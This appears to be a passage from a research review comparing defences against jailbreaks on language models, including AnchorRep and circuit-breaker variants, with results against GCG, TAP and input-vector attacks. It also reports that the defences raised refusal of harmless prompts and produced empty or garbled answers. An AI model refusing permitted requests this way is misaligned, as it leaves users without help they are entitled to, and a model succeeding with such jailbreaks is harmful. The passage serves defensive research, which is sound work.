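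The new method also did better on the test with translated and recapitalised text, with values of up to 0.80 by distance and 0.70 by angle. However, its training data included many jailbreaks, so it is less attack-agnostic than the original circuit breakers, although GCG and the attack on input vectors may have been new to it. When Wertheizer and colleagues retrained it, it garbled 28.4% of Llama's answers and 33.6% of Mistral's on OR-Bench, and Mistral lost 32 points on a general knowledge test. The settings may have caused this, but such methods are evidently easy to get wrong.

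AnchorRep, by Wertheizer and colleagues, again trains without attacks and needs only 30 harmful prompts. Attacks transfer more easily between related models that arrange harmful prompts in similar ways internally, so AnchorRep trains a model to arrange them differently from a second, fixed model. Other losses push harmful prompts towards refusal and keep harmless answers unchanged.

On five defended models, at most 1.1% of attacks developed on other models succeeded, and none of the OR-Bench answers was gibberish. The defended models often gave fluent answers with no usable content, such as descriptions of invented devices. Wertheizer and colleagues read these answers and counted them as safe, so the success rates depend partly on their judgement.

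One of their experiments casts doubt on the explanation. When they removed the loss that makes the two models' arrangements differ, Mistral still resisted all the transferred attacks, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 32 points. The push towards refusal therefore seems enough to stop these attacks, and the difference in arrangement helps limit needless refusals.

AnchorRep was also weaker when the attacker worked directly on the defended model. TAP succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50% before training, and an attack on input vectors succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that TAP succeeds because it changes the meaning of a request instead of adding a string of characters. Both their group and Simko and colleagues ran standard attacks against their defended models, a harder test than a fixed list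 of prompts, but neither group designed a new attack around its own defence.
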